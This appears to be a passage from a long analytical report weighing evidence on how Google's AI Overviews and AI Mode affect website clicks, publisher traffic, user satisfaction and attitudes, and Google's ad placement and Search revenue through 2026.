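Other ways of calculating the loss give similar results. The plain averages for the two groups were 0.52 and 0.64, a fall of 19 percent, but that figure includes the chance difference on searches where no summary was due. Counting by person gives about 13 percent. Over the two weeks, people in the control group made about 51 organic clicks each, and those in the hidden-summary group made about 8 more each on searches where a summary was due.

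The overall loss of clicks depends heavily on how often Google shows summaries. If the effect per summary stayed the same, showing them on 18 percent of searches would reduce clicks by about 7 percent, and showing them on 67 percent would reduce clicks by about 25 percent.

AI Overviews are also not the main reason people leave Google without clicking. Half of all searches in the experiment ended without a visit to another website even when the summaries were hidden, compared with 60 percent when Google showed them. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an estimate that up to 68 percent of American Google searches ended that way in early 2026. Most of those searches would probably have ended the same way without AI Overviews.

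AI Mode may divert more traffic than AI Overviews do. People the extension sent to AI Mode made 0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the control group, even though Agarwal and Sen counted a whole conversation as one search. The comparison is only suggestive, because many people in the AI Mode group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, and those who stayed may have been unusually happy to get their answers from AI.

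### The Pew panel

The most widely quoted evidence on clicks comes from an older study, Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). It used the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults, the same panel that supplied the 18 percent trigger rate. People clicked an ordinary search result on 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. They stopped browsing altogether after 26 percent of visits to pages with a summary and 16 percent of visits to pages without one.

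Pew did not control who saw summaries, so its figures have the problem the experiment was designed to avoid. Chapekis and colleagues tried to reduce it with a statistical model that adjusted for the length and wording of each query and for differences between people. In the model's baseline case, the odds of clicking a result were about half as high when a summary was present. The gap was somewhat narrower for longer queries. They make no causal claim, because two queries can have the same length and grammar but call for different amounts of reading. For example, "when is the next full moon" and "why is the lawn turning brown" are both six-word questions, but only the first can be answered in one line.

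Google told reporters that Pew's study had "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", according to PPC Land. Pew stood by the findings. Pixel Envy's *That Pew Report Is Sure Looking Like a Foundational Text, Unfortunately* quotes a BBC report in which Pew's Aaron Smith said they were broadly consistent with those of web analytics firms.

Google's criticism has some basis. All the searches came from 647 of the 900 panelists, and people vary a lot in how often they click. Pew also counted a click only if the next address a person visited matched a link on the copy of the results page Pew collected in April. If a news story had dropped off the page by then, Pew would have recorded the visit as leaving Google for another site. This probably helps explain why Pew's click rates are so much lower than the experiment's.

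The comparison between Pew's 8 and 15 percent is more useful than either number alone. The first is 47 percent lower than the second, which is fairly close to the experiment's 38 percent, and the experiment didn't rely on re-collected pages or compare different kinds of query. Google's objections may apply to Pew's exact percentages, but they do little to explain why the randomised experiment found the same pattern.

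### Wikipedia's lost visitors

The experiment and the Pew study followed people for a few weeks. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) instead measured what happened to Wikipedia when Google introduced AI Overviews, using the site's public records of how many readers reach each article from search engines.

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until much later. About 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while German and French Wikipedia have mostly European readers. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan therefore matched about 500,000 English articles with German articles on the same subjects, and about 531,000 with French ones. They compared traffic in the five months before the launch with traffic in the eight months starting with the launch.

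Search traffic to the average English article fell from 4,222.1 visits a month to 3,559.1, or by about 16 percent. AI Overviews can't have caused all of that, because traffic to the German articles also fell, from 624.5 to 556.8. The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without AI Overviews both languages would have changed in the same proportion. The estimated effect comes from dividing one change by the other:

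(3,559.1 ÷ 4,222.1) ÷ (556.8 ÷ 624.5) ≈ 0.945.

English articles therefore lost 5.45 percent of their search traffic relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French ones. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

These figures come from the paper's 27 October 2026 version. They replace the fall of about 15 percent that work published earlier in the year often cites, presumably from a previous version of the paper.

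The result assumes that English and German traffic would have moved together without AI Overviews. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the fall remains statistically significant if traffic in the two languages would have drifted apart after the launch by up to 40 percent of the largest shift between them beforehand (35 percent in the comparison with French). A drift as large as that earlier shift could therefore account for the result. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gives a fall of 16.5 percent, which supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

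The 5 percent fall is not directly comparable with the experiment's 38 percent. The 38 percent applies to searches that would show a summary, while the 5 percent covers all of English Wikipedia's search traffic, including readers in countries without the feature, people using other search engines, and American searches that produced no summary.

A rough calculation narrows the gap between the estimates. If 40 percent of the traffic was American and 90 percent of that came from Google, only 36 percent of the total could have been affected at first. A 5 percent overall loss would then mean a loss of about 14 percent within that group. If a summary reduces visits from a search by 38 percent, summaries would have had to appear on nearly four in ten of the American searches that could lead to Wikipedia. That share is high for 2024, though not impossible for factual questions, and the required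 share is lower after Britain, India and other countries got the feature that August. Wikipedia may therefore have lost about as much per summary as the websites in the experiment.

### Google's case that traffic is stable

Google's fullest reply to claims of lost traffic is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (Reid, 2025), an August post by the head of Google Search. Reid wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year. Reid attributed reports of dramatic declines to poor methods, isolated examples, and losses that happened before Google added AI to Search.

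Reid gave no totals, so nobody outside Google can check the claim. It could be true even if AI Overviews reduce clicks per search, because total clicks also depend on the number of searches. If summaries removed 16 percent of clicks per search, people would have to make about 19 percent more searches to keep the total the same. Google's searches have grown over the years, and a couple of years of growth might be enough.

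The disagreement is about how many visits websites would have received without AI Overviews. Google's argument holds only if the summaries caused the extra searches. If people would have searched more anyway, websites are getting fewer visits than they would have without the summaries, even though the total hasn't fallen. The total can also stay stable while clicks shift from some websites to others. Reid acknowledged that some websites were losing traffic while others gained, and that people with simple questions might not click at all.

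### Are the remaining clicks better?

Reid also claimed that the average click had become more valuable, and that Google was sending websites slightly more "quality clicks" than a year before, meaning clicks where the person doesn't quickly return to the results page. Taylor's claim about longer visits covered only people who click through from an AI Overview.

If summaries mainly replace brief visits, the remaining visits in the experiment should have been longer on average among people who saw summaries.

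AI Overviews seem to have removed engaged visits along with brief ones. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen compared how often people used the back button to return to Google, how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything, and how long they stayed on the page. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference between the groups on any of these measures.

This is better evidence than Google's, because Google compared one year with another and many things change in a year. It doesn't quite settle Taylor's narrower claim. Clicks on links inside a summary are so few that they could lead to longer visits without changing the overall average much. Time on a page is also difficult to measure, because a person can leave a tab open without reading it. But those few clicks would have to be extraordinarily valuable to make up for a loss of 38 percent.

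### Did Reddit gain?

Reid wrote that people were moving towards forums, videos and first-hand accounts. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) offers some independent support for this. It found that AI Overviews increased activity on Reddit, a large collection of discussion forums.

Google lists Reddit's sexually explicit forums in its ordinary results but does not cite them in AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues used 34,329 of these forums as a comparison group for 70,683 general ones from January 2024 to July 2025. They treated 15 August 2024, when AI Overviews expanded to six more countries, as the start of the effect. Relative to the comparison group, the general forums gained 12.6 comments a day, an increase of 12.0 percent, and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4 percent.

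The increase was larger in forums about opinions and personal experience (about 18 comments a day) than in those about facts (about 8). Zhang and colleagues explain this with two opposing effects. A summary can replace a page that people visit for a fact, such as the capital of France, but it can also make people aware of pages it can't replace, such as a long conversation about what it is like to live in Paris.

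The study measured comments, though, and most people who visit a forum never write one. Visits could have fallen while comments rose if the readers who stopped coming had quick questions and would never have commented.

The size of the effect is uncertain too. Daily comments in the general forums rose from 105.4 to 114.5, while those in the excluded forums fell from 32.3 to 28.8. More than a quarter of the estimated gain therefore comes from the decline in the excluded forums, which may have had causes that did not affect the general forums. Because the groups differ so much in size, comparing proportional changes, as the Wikipedia study did, would give a gain of about 22 percent instead of 12.

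Reddit is also an unusual case because, as Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan note, it has a data-sharing agreement with Google and was among the sources that AI Overviews cited most. It may no longer have been a top source by spring 2026, when it received less than 1 percent of the citations that Xu and colleagues collected.

When Zhang and colleagues extended their data to December 2025, they found that the extra benefit for experience-based forums had largely disappeared after the launch of AI Mode. People who can ask follow-up questions on Google may have less reason to read the original discussion.

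### How much traffic have publishers lost?

Publishers' own figures show much larger losses than any of these studies. The broadest come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news websites. *Global publisher Google traffic dropped by a third in 2025* (Tobitt, 2026) reports Chartbeat's data for more than 2,500 sites. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) gives a later figure for hundreds of publishers. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, an American trade association, and *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) covers a single large media company.

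| Publishers | Period | Fall in visits from Google Search |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Next survey (median) | eight weeks in mid-2025, against a year earlier | 10% |
| Over 2,500 news websites | November 2024 to November 2025 | 33% |
| Hundreds of publishers | July 2025 to July 2026 | 40% |
| Ziff Davis | reported November 2026 | about 37% |

Individual cases can be far worse. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the British competition regulator that click-through rates fell by as much as 89 percent in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That figure is the worst case, not the average. Xu and colleagues mention a travel blog, The Planet D, that closed after losing 90 percent of its traffic. But Google is right that isolated examples can't show what happened to websites in general, especially since businesses that have been badly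 hurt are more likely to talk about it.

A website's total traffic can fall much less than its search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports that page views from Google Search fell 34 percent between December 2024 and December 2025. Average weekly page views from all sources fell 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios describes as normal for a year with fewer elections. A newspaper with many subscribers can survive a drop in search traffic that would put a travel blog out of business.

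### How much of the loss is due to AI Overviews?

The timing of some losses rules out AI Overviews as the only cause. Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, according to UCLA Anderson Review. AI Overviews were not publicly available for the first two of those three years.

The choice of starting month can also exaggerate a fall. Chartbeat's 33 percent fall is measured from November 2024, when the United States held a presidential election. Tobitt reports a fall in search traffic of only 21 percent since May 2023. If both figures end in November 2025, traffic was about 18 percent higher in November 2024 than in May 2023, so part of the later fall may have been a return to normal. A return to normal after November 2024 doesn't explain the 40 percent fall, which is measured from July 2025.

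Several other things were reducing traffic at the same time. Visits from Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles that people read without typing a search, fell 15 percent in 2025, according to Axios. Some people have also replaced searches with chatbots. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that people who adopt chatbots make about 20 percent fewer searches. Publishers get little of this traffic back from chatbots, which supply less than 1 percent of their page views. AI Mode was also growing quickly, and it probably sends websites even fewer visitors than an ordinary results page with a summary.

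Sources agree less about whether readers are also losing the habit of visiting news websites. Clarkson-Bennett (2026), in *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing*, argues that visits from people who go straight to a publisher's site or search for it by name had been falling for some time, and that AI is not the root cause. But Southern (2026), in *Google Search Decline Steepened To 40% YoY For Publishers*, reports that direct visits grew while visits from Google fell. If that pattern is general, publishers are losing visits more because of changes at Google than because readers have become less loyal.

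The figures also vary by region. PPC Land reports that in the second quarter of 2026, search engines' share of publishers' page views fell by five percentage points in Southeast Asia, Southern Europe and Latin America. In Africa it rose from 41 to 48 percent, although Google offers AI Overviews there too.

The experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the fall in publishers' search traffic AI Overviews could explain. Abu-Fadel says the 40 percent fall was twice as steep as the previous year's, which suggests a fall of about 20 percent in the year to July 2025. Together, the two falls would have cut search traffic by about 52 percent since July 2024, soon after AI Overviews launched in America. If AI Overviews removed 16 percent of clicks, as in the experiment, they would account for roughly a quarter of that decline on a proportional scale.

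The share could be much larger for publishers whose readers mostly arrive by asking questions, or on phones if summaries have a stronger effect there. But even if every search that might have led to these publishers had produced a summary, the loss would have been 38 percent, still less than 52 percent. AI Overviews have clearly reduced publishers' traffic, but they probably don't account for most of the traffic that the average publisher in Chartbeat's data has lost since 2024.

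## Do AI Overviews help the people who see them?

AI Overviews probably save people a little effort, but the best independent test found no sign that they make people more satisfied with Google. Google says people are happier with the summaries and search more because of them. It has published one percentage to support this but hasn't explained how it calculated the figure.

### Google's evidence

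In August 2025 Reid wrote that Google's data showed people were "happier with the experience" and searching more than ever, but gave no satisfaction scores and did not explain how Google measured happiness. The evidence on searching came from Alphabet's July 2025 results. According to PPC Land, Nick Fox repeated it on social media the next day, saying AI Overviews were driving over 10 percent more queries globally "for the types of queries that show them".

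The qualification makes the claim much smaller than it sounds. If those types of query make up 42 percent of searches, as in the American desktop experiment, a 10 percent rise in them increases the total by about 4 percent. If they make up 18 percent, as in the Pew data, the total rises by less than 2 percent. Further down the same article, PPC Land omits the qualification and describes the increase as 10 percent of "overall query volume".

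Some of the extra queries may also have replaced others. A gardener who used to type the name of a favourite gardening website might now type "how do I get rid of clover". That is still one search, but searches for a website's name rarely show summaries, while questions often do. Fox's post gave no baseline, so it is unclear whether Google compared people with and without summaries or one year with another.

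Even a real increase in searching would not show that people benefited. People may search more because a useful summary prompts new questions, or because a muddled one makes them rephrase the original question. A perfect answer could even reduce searching. To tell these cases apart, Google would need to report whether people found what they wanted.

### Did people miss the summaries?

Agarwal and Sen's experiment tested both of Google's claims by hiding AI Overviews from a random group of people for two weeks. People who saw the summaries made 98 searches on average, about 5 more than people who didn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and Agarwal and Sen concluded that hiding the summaries did not change how often people searched.

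That conclusion is too strong as a reply to Google, because the experiment was too small to confirm or refute Google's claim. People vary so much in how often they search that the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of hiding the summaries runs from about 22 fewer searches per person to 12 more. If Google's 10 percent applied to this group, hiding the summaries would have removed about 4 searches per person, close to the 5 that Agarwal and Sen found.

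After participants had used Google Search for two weeks, with or without AI summaries, Agarwal and Sen asked them to rate their overall satisfaction with it, the quality of the information and how easy the information was to find. They had already paid the participants and told them that their answers would not affect the payment. On each question, people with and without summaries gave the same average rating to one decimal place, either 4.0 or 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5.

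Few people noticed that the summaries were gone, even though AI Overviews usually appear at the top of the page. Agarwal and Sen read the comments of those who were unsure and found that none had guessed what the extension did.

### Why might a benefit not show up?

The simplest explanation is that people are about equally happy with the page whether or not it shows an AI Overview. Agarwal gave this interpretation in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*. In this account, people read whatever is at the top and stop if it answers their question, and when there is no summary, they open a link instead.

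The summaries could also help people too little for the survey to detect. About 700 people stayed in the two main groups for the full two weeks, and over 90 percent of participants took the survey. If their ratings varied by about one point, which is typical for a five-point scale, the survey could easily have missed a true difference of 0.1 points between the groups. People were also already fairly satisfied, which left limited room for improvement.

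Time savings are especially easy to miss in a survey. Agarwal told Seufert that a summary might make a search slightly more convenient without the person remembering it two weeks later. If each summary saved ten seconds, the average participant would have seen about 41 of them and saved roughly seven minutes in two weeks. Hardly anyone would mention that, though it would add up to a lot of time across two billion users.

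AI Overviews seem to have saved people some effort. When Google showed a summary, people opened fewer websites, and any increase in their searches was small enough to be due to chance, so many of them presumably got an answer they considered good enough. These answers weren't necessarily correct, because people can be just as satisfied with a wrong answer if they believe it. The cited pages fail to support about one claim in nine.

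Two weeks may also be too short for people to change how they search. After the main experiment, Agarwal and Sen swapped the two groups, and about 60 percent of people kept the extension. The effect on clicks was similar, which suggests that clicking habits adjust quickly. Sen did not give Seufert satisfaction scores from this second period.

Of these explanations, a small benefit seems the most likely, because people evidently use the summaries but do not miss them. The experiment can't rule out that there is no benefit at all. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), the revised paper, goes further than the evidence when it concludes in its abstract that AI Overviews divert traffic "without improving the user experience". The abstract's earlier wording, "no measurable improvements", is more accurate.

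### The people sent to AI Mode

Agarwal and Sen's survey could detect a large change. In their third group, whose searches all went to AI Mode, those who stayed rated Google between 2.9 and 3.2 on the same three questions, about a point lower than everyone else.

The drop-out rate was similar in the two main groups but much higher in the AI Mode group, so Agarwal and Sen treat the AI Mode results as exploratory. The full AI Mode group, including those who dropped out, may have liked it even less than these scores suggest.

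The low scores are also a poor guide to how well AI Mode works in normal use, because the extension imposed it on every search, including those where somebody only wanted to reach their bank's website. A person who opens AI Mode to plan a holiday may like it very much. Google has also changed the model behind AI Mode since the experiment ended in February 2026.

### How often do people see and trust the summaries?

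Surveys can reach many more people than experiments can, but they depend on what people remember. They also usually cover AI summaries in general, including those on Bing and other search engines.

Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 American adults in August 2025 for *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results*. About 45 percent said they saw the summaries often or extremely often, and another 20 percent said they saw them sometimes. Sixty-two percent of adults under 30 said they saw them at least often, compared with 23 percent of those 65 and older.

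People are not very good at estimating how often they see AI summaries. In July 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 Americans how often they had seen one in the past week, and 44 percent said on every search or almost every search. No American trigger rate measured so far is high enough to make that typical. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, 54 percent of people across six countries said they had seen an AI answer to a search in the past week. The figure for France was 29 percent, a year before AI Overviews arrived there. Some of the French respondents may have used another search engine, and others may have mistaken an ordinary result for an AI answer.

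People may also see a summary without reading it. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans overall say they read AI search summaries* (2026) reports a February survey in which 60 percent of American adults said they ever read them, 30 percent said they didn't, and 10 percent were unsure. Only 38 percent of those 65 and older said they read them. A Morning Consult poll (2025) found that 58 percent consulted AI summaries at least as often as they scrolled down to the standard results.

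In the August 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 20 percent of people who had seen the summaries called them extremely or very useful, 52 percent somewhat useful, and 28 percent not too useful or not useful at all. These results are more consistent with a small benefit than with the "tremendous" response Reid described.

Reported trust depends on the question. In the same survey, 53 percent had at least some trust in the summaries, but only 6 percent trusted them a lot. The Reuters Institute found that 50 percent of those who had seen AI answers trusted them, often because they were quick and drew on a lot of information. *Only 28% Of Americans Trust AI Search* (Jarboe, 2026) reports a much lower figure from a YouGov survey, in which the United States ranked last of 19 markets. That survey was about AI search in general, so it doesn't show that trust in AI Overviews fell.

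### Do people check the sources?

Limited trust would matter less if people checked the summaries, and many say they do. Among respondents to the Reuters Institute survey who had seen AI answers, 33 percent said they always or often clicked the links, 37 percent sometimes, and 28 percent rarely or never. Some said they used the answer as a starting point and then looked elsewhere, especially on health or politics.

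People probably click on sources much less often than they say they do. In Pew's browsing records, people clicked a source inside the summary on about 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. If a third of people clicked on half the summaries they saw, and everyone else never clicked, the rate would be about 17 percent. The two studies covered different people, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. People may overestimate because they remember the few times they checked, or because they count clicks on the ordinary results below the summary.

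The people who click the links may not be checking for errors either. In the Reuters Institute survey, 46 percent of those who trusted AI answers said they regularly clicked the links, compared with 20 percent of those who distrusted the answers. If people clicked mainly to catch mistakes, those who distrusted the answers should click more often. The Reuters Institute suggests that people use the links to learn more, but notes that checking sources could also lead people to trust the answers.

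### Can a summary change what people think?

A summary that people rarely check could influence their opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) tested this in April 2025 by showing 2,004 American adults an imitation Google results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, four describing benefits, four describing harms and four neutral.

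Some people saw only these results. For the rest, the researchers added a summary of about 100 words, labelled "AI Overview", at the top or in the middle of the page. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote it from the twelve results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms. Everyone then rated their attitude to the subject, how likely they were to consume the product or support the practice, and their view of a related policy. The table shows how far, on a six-point scale, each summary moved the average towards its own position.

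| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Intended behaviour | 0.15 (not significant) | 0.35 |
| Policy view | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.34 |

The largest of these shifts is about a quarter of the normal spread of opinion between people, which is modest but a lot for a single short text. The summaries contained no information that wasn't in the results below them, and people spent about the same time on the page with or without a summary, so the effect came from what the summary emphasised. Putting the summary at the top instead of the middle shifted attitudes further but had no significant effect on intentions or policy views.

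Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the subject and on those who trusted AI more. People trusted summaries of benefits and summaries of harms about equally. Since each summary left out half the argument, their trust was a poor guide to whether a summary was balanced.

The experiment shows that a one-sided summary can persuade people, but it doesn't show how often Google's summaries are one-sided. A balanced summary might have little effect, and an accurate one might correct a false belief about raw milk. The comparison group saw no summary, so the same paragraph written by a person might have been just as persuasive. The links did not work, the websites were fictitious, and people answered the questions immediately, so in real life the effect could be smaller or fade over time.

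Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite the experiment in their study of AI Overviews but leave open whether errors in Google's real summaries change what people believe. To find out, researchers would have to show people real summaries, including some with known errors, and test what they believed days or weeks later.

### Can people turn the summaries off?

People can't turn off AI Overviews, but they can avoid them one search at a time by choosing the Web tab, which may be under "More". Adding "&udm=14" to the end of the results page's address also shows only links, and some browser extensions add it to every search automatically. The people who avoided AI Mode in the experiment used such extensions.

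The Star's *People are already skipping search links in favour of AI summaries* (2025) notes that most people do not use the easy way to hide the summaries. This is weak evidence that people want the summaries. Many have probably never heard of the Web tab, which hides them, and choosing it for every search takes more effort than scrolling past a summary.

Many people tell pollsters they want more control over AI summaries. In the Verasight survey, 22 percent would turn them off for all searches and 28 percent for some, while 25 percent were unsure. A YouGov survey of 1,167 American adults in February 2025 found that only 21 percent thought search engines should present results as AI summaries by default. Both surveys are more than a year old, and people may have grown used to the summaries since then.

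Agarwal suggested to Seufert that Google could show only a line or two of each summary, or ask people whether they wanted to see it. The share who said yes would directly measure demand for the summaries.

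## How does Google earn money from pages with AI Overviews?

Google earns money from pages with AI Overviews as it does from other results pages, mainly by charging advertisers for clicks. Ads can appear above, below or inside the summary, but in a spring 2026 count, about 98 percent of summaries were on pages with no ads.

More searches give Google more chances to sell ads, which explains why an advertising executive presented search statistics in March 2026. According to Akintaro, Taylor said the move to longer, more conversational queries was increasing both commercial searches and total searches. Longer queries used to be hard to sell ads against, because a shop can bid on "lawn mower" but can't list every way somebody might describe needing one. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said in Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026) that Gemini's ability to identify what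 people want had made it easier to place ads on such searches.

Taylor also had investors' concerns to address. When Google began its wide rollout of ads in the summaries, Fortune (2024) reported that some investors feared AI answers would eat into Search, by far the company's most lucrative business. The two billion figure counts users without measuring how many of them saw an ad, so it is less reassuring than it sounds.

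### Where the ads can appear

Google began showing ads inside the summaries on phones in the United States in October 2024. It extended them to American desktop computers in May 2025 and to 11 more countries on 19 December 2025. According to PPC Land, Google did not formally announce the December expansion, and advertisers learned of it from a change to a help page. The new countries included Nigeria and the Philippines, where the ads had been available for only three months when Taylor told reporters there about ads "within" the summaries.

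That help page, Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, sets different rules for the two placements.

| | Above or below the summary | Inside the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Where | Every market with AI Overviews | 12 countries, in English |
| Types of ad | Text, shopping, local and app ads | Text and shopping ads |
| How Google chooses | Its existing auction and signals | The ad must also suit the summary's text |

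Six of the 12 countries are in Asia: India, Pakistan, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and the Philippines. The others are the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Kenya and Nigeria. None is in Europe. The list had not changed by late August 2026, when Rijo (2026) described the rules in *Explaining AI Overviews*.

A single ad can't appear in both positions at once. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Ginny Marvin, who answers advertisers' questions for Google, confirmed this in May 2025, but only as the rule "at this time".

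### How Google matches an ad to a summary

Google's own example is the question "why is my pool green and how do I clean it". The person hasn't asked to buy anything, but the summary may suggest vacuuming the pool, and Google's software can infer from the question and the summary that a pool vacuum would be useful. It then looks for suitable ads in businesses' existing campaigns. To appear inside the summary, an ad has to win the auction and be relevant to both the question and the summary's text.

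Placing ads inside AI Overviews gives Google a financial reason to prefer summaries that mention things people can buy. There is no evidence that Google writes them that way. Researchers could look for evidence by comparing summaries of the same questions in countries with and without ads inside the summaries.

Google does not show ads inside summaries on sensitive subjects, including adult content, alcohol, gambling, finance, healthcare and politics. This exclusion applies only to ads inside the summary, so someone who asks about mortgages may still see a lender's ad directly above it.

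Advertisers can't request that their ads appear inside AI Overviews or opt out of having them there. To be eligible, an ad must use targeting that lets Google's software decide which searches suit it, such as broad match, which goes beyond the exact keywords the advertiser has chosen. A business could presumably stay out of the summaries by bidding only on exact phrases and running no shopping ads, but it would also lose many other customers.

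Advertisers also cannot see separate results for ads inside AI Overviews, because Google counts them as "Top Ads" together with ads in other prominent positions. Google gives no reason on its help page for ruling out targeting and opt-outs. It says it does not report these ads separately because the format is at an early stage, it is still working out what reporting should look like, and its reports focus on what advertisers can act on. The last reason is weak, because advertisers could act on separate results if Google let them choose the placement. If these ads brought fewer sales per click, businesses would want to pay less for them, but the combined reporting makes this hard to find out.

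Google says people find the ads inside summaries helpful. Its source is internal data from 2024, before the ads appeared on desktop or outside the United States.

### How often do ads appear?

In their study of trending American searches, Xu and colleagues recorded the sponsored results on the 7,583 pages with summaries. Only 164 of those pages (2.16 percent) had any. On 39 pages (0.51 percent), an ad appeared above the summary, and on the other 125, ads appeared only below it. They found no ads inside a summary.

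Adthena, a company that sells software to search advertisers, did find ads inside AI Overviews in November 2025. Rijo reports that they appeared on about 13 of 25,000 results pages, or 0.052 percent. The rate per summary would be higher if some of those pages had no summary. At 0.052 percent, Xu and colleagues would have expected about four such ads among their summaries, with only about a 2 percent chance of finding none. Either the placement had not become more common by the spring, or trending searches attract fewer of these ads than the searches Adthena checked.

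The second explanation is very likely at least partly right. People search for plumbers, running shoes and car insurance at a fairly steady rate, so those searches seldom trend, even though businesses pay well to appear on them. Shopping made up only 0.3 percent of the sample, and cars 0.2 percent. Xu and colleagues say that their method gives too little weight to commercial searches. The 2.16 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often people see ads beside summaries overall, and the true share could be many times higher.

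Xu and colleagues also conclude that the summaries add to Google's advertising space without replacing any of it, because the ads and summaries occupied separate parts of the page. This doesn't follow. They recorded ads only on pages with a summary, so they can't tell whether those pages would have carried more or fewer ads without one.

### Who loses the clicks?

Agarwal and Sen ran a randomised experiment on American desktop computers in early 2026. AI Overviews reduced organic clicks to websites but did not significantly change clicks on sponsored results, which advertisers pay Google for.

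One reason may be that summaries mostly appear on searches that never produced many ad clicks, such as questions about why the sky is blue. The experiment could also have missed a small effect. With about 700 people in the two main groups, it was too small to detect a 1 percent change in ad clicks, yet 1 percent of Google's Search revenue is more than $600 million a quarter.

Many of the websites that lose visits also depend on advertising. Xu and colleagues checked the pages that summaries cited against a list that ad-blocking software uses to recognise ads. Of the 61,212 links, 30,994 (50.6 percent) led to pages with ads. This is a minimum, because the study did not open links to social media and counted them all as having no ads. Without those links, the share is 59 percent.

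The share was highest for hobbies and leisure (63 percent) and sport (60 percent), and under 30 percent for health and travel. Health and travel websites may be no safer, since many need visitors for subscriptions or bookings. The count covers how many pages had ads but not what those ads earned, so it can't be used to work out how much money publishers lost. Xu and colleagues mention that the music site Stereogum blamed AI Overviews for a 70 percent fall in its advertising revenue.

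Google shares some of these losses because it also sells ads on other companies' websites and apps. Its revenue from that business fell 2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, to $7.8 billion, and 4 percent in the first quarter of 2026, to $7 billion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google showed 14 percent fewer ads on partner sites in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI Overviews may have contributed to these declines by reducing visits to those sites, but Search brings in eight or nine times as much revenue as this business.

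### Search revenue since mid-2025

Alphabet reports its revenue from Search on a line called "Google Search & other", which also includes ads in products such as Maps. That revenue was about $56.6 billion in the third quarter of 2025, $63.1 billion in the fourth, and $60.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A fall after the fourth quarter is normal because that quarter includes the Christmas shopping season. Revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

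| Quarter | Growth on a year earlier | Growth without currency effects (rough) | Google on the amount of searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | 17% | 16% | more use than ever before |
| January–March 2026 | 19% | 16% | queries at an all-time high |
| April–June 2026 | 17% | 16% | a record during the World Cup |
| July–September 2026 | 12% | 12% | fastest query growth in five years |

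The third column adjusts for exchange rates, because a weaker dollar makes foreign sales look larger in Alphabet's accounts. Alphabet does not publish a currency-adjusted figure for Search, so the column subtracts the currency effect on the whole company's revenue. That effect was three percentage points in the first quarter of 2026, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), and about one point in the quarters before and after. Search may be more exposed to exchange rates than the rest of the company.

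On this rough measure, Search grew steadily for three quarters and then slowed abruptly. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) describes the October results as a second straight quarter of slower growth. That matches the published figures, but exchange rates alone could explain the first slowdown, from 19 to 17 percent.

Alphabet's quarterly filing gives a second view of the third quarter. Rijo reports that people clicked on 8 percent more ads than a year before and that each click cost advertisers 4 percent more. Together these give

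1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12,

or the 12 percent growth in revenue. Google has not said how fast searches were growing. If it was faster than 8 percent, people were clicking on fewer ads per search.

Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on 29 October, their worst day since the company began trading in 2004, after search revenue came in about $1.6 billion below analysts' forecasts. Another cause was that Alphabet had spent $9.1 billion more cash in the quarter than it brought in.

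### Why does AI Mode earn less?

*Google Search Queries Hit a Five-Year High, and Search Revenue Didn't Follow* (Forrester, 2026) lists four reasons Schindler gave investors for the slowdown. Currency was the largest. Some Asian retailers had cut their advertising after the European Union ended a tax exemption for cheap imports, and media companies were spending less now that the World Cup was over. The fourth reason was that AI Mode queries were growing quickly and earned less than ordinary searches. Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer, added that Search had started growing faster in the third quarter of 2025, which made the comparison harder.

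Forrester, who runs a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, estimates that currency explains one or two of the five points of lost growth. He argues that AI Mode is the only cause on the list that will keep growing, because Google is promoting it. He is right that the other causes should fade, but AI Mode's low earnings could also be temporary, because Google has only recently begun selling ads there. *Is AI Mode doomed?* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google was still in the early stages of testing those ads in February 2026 and extended them to ten more countries in the week of the October results.

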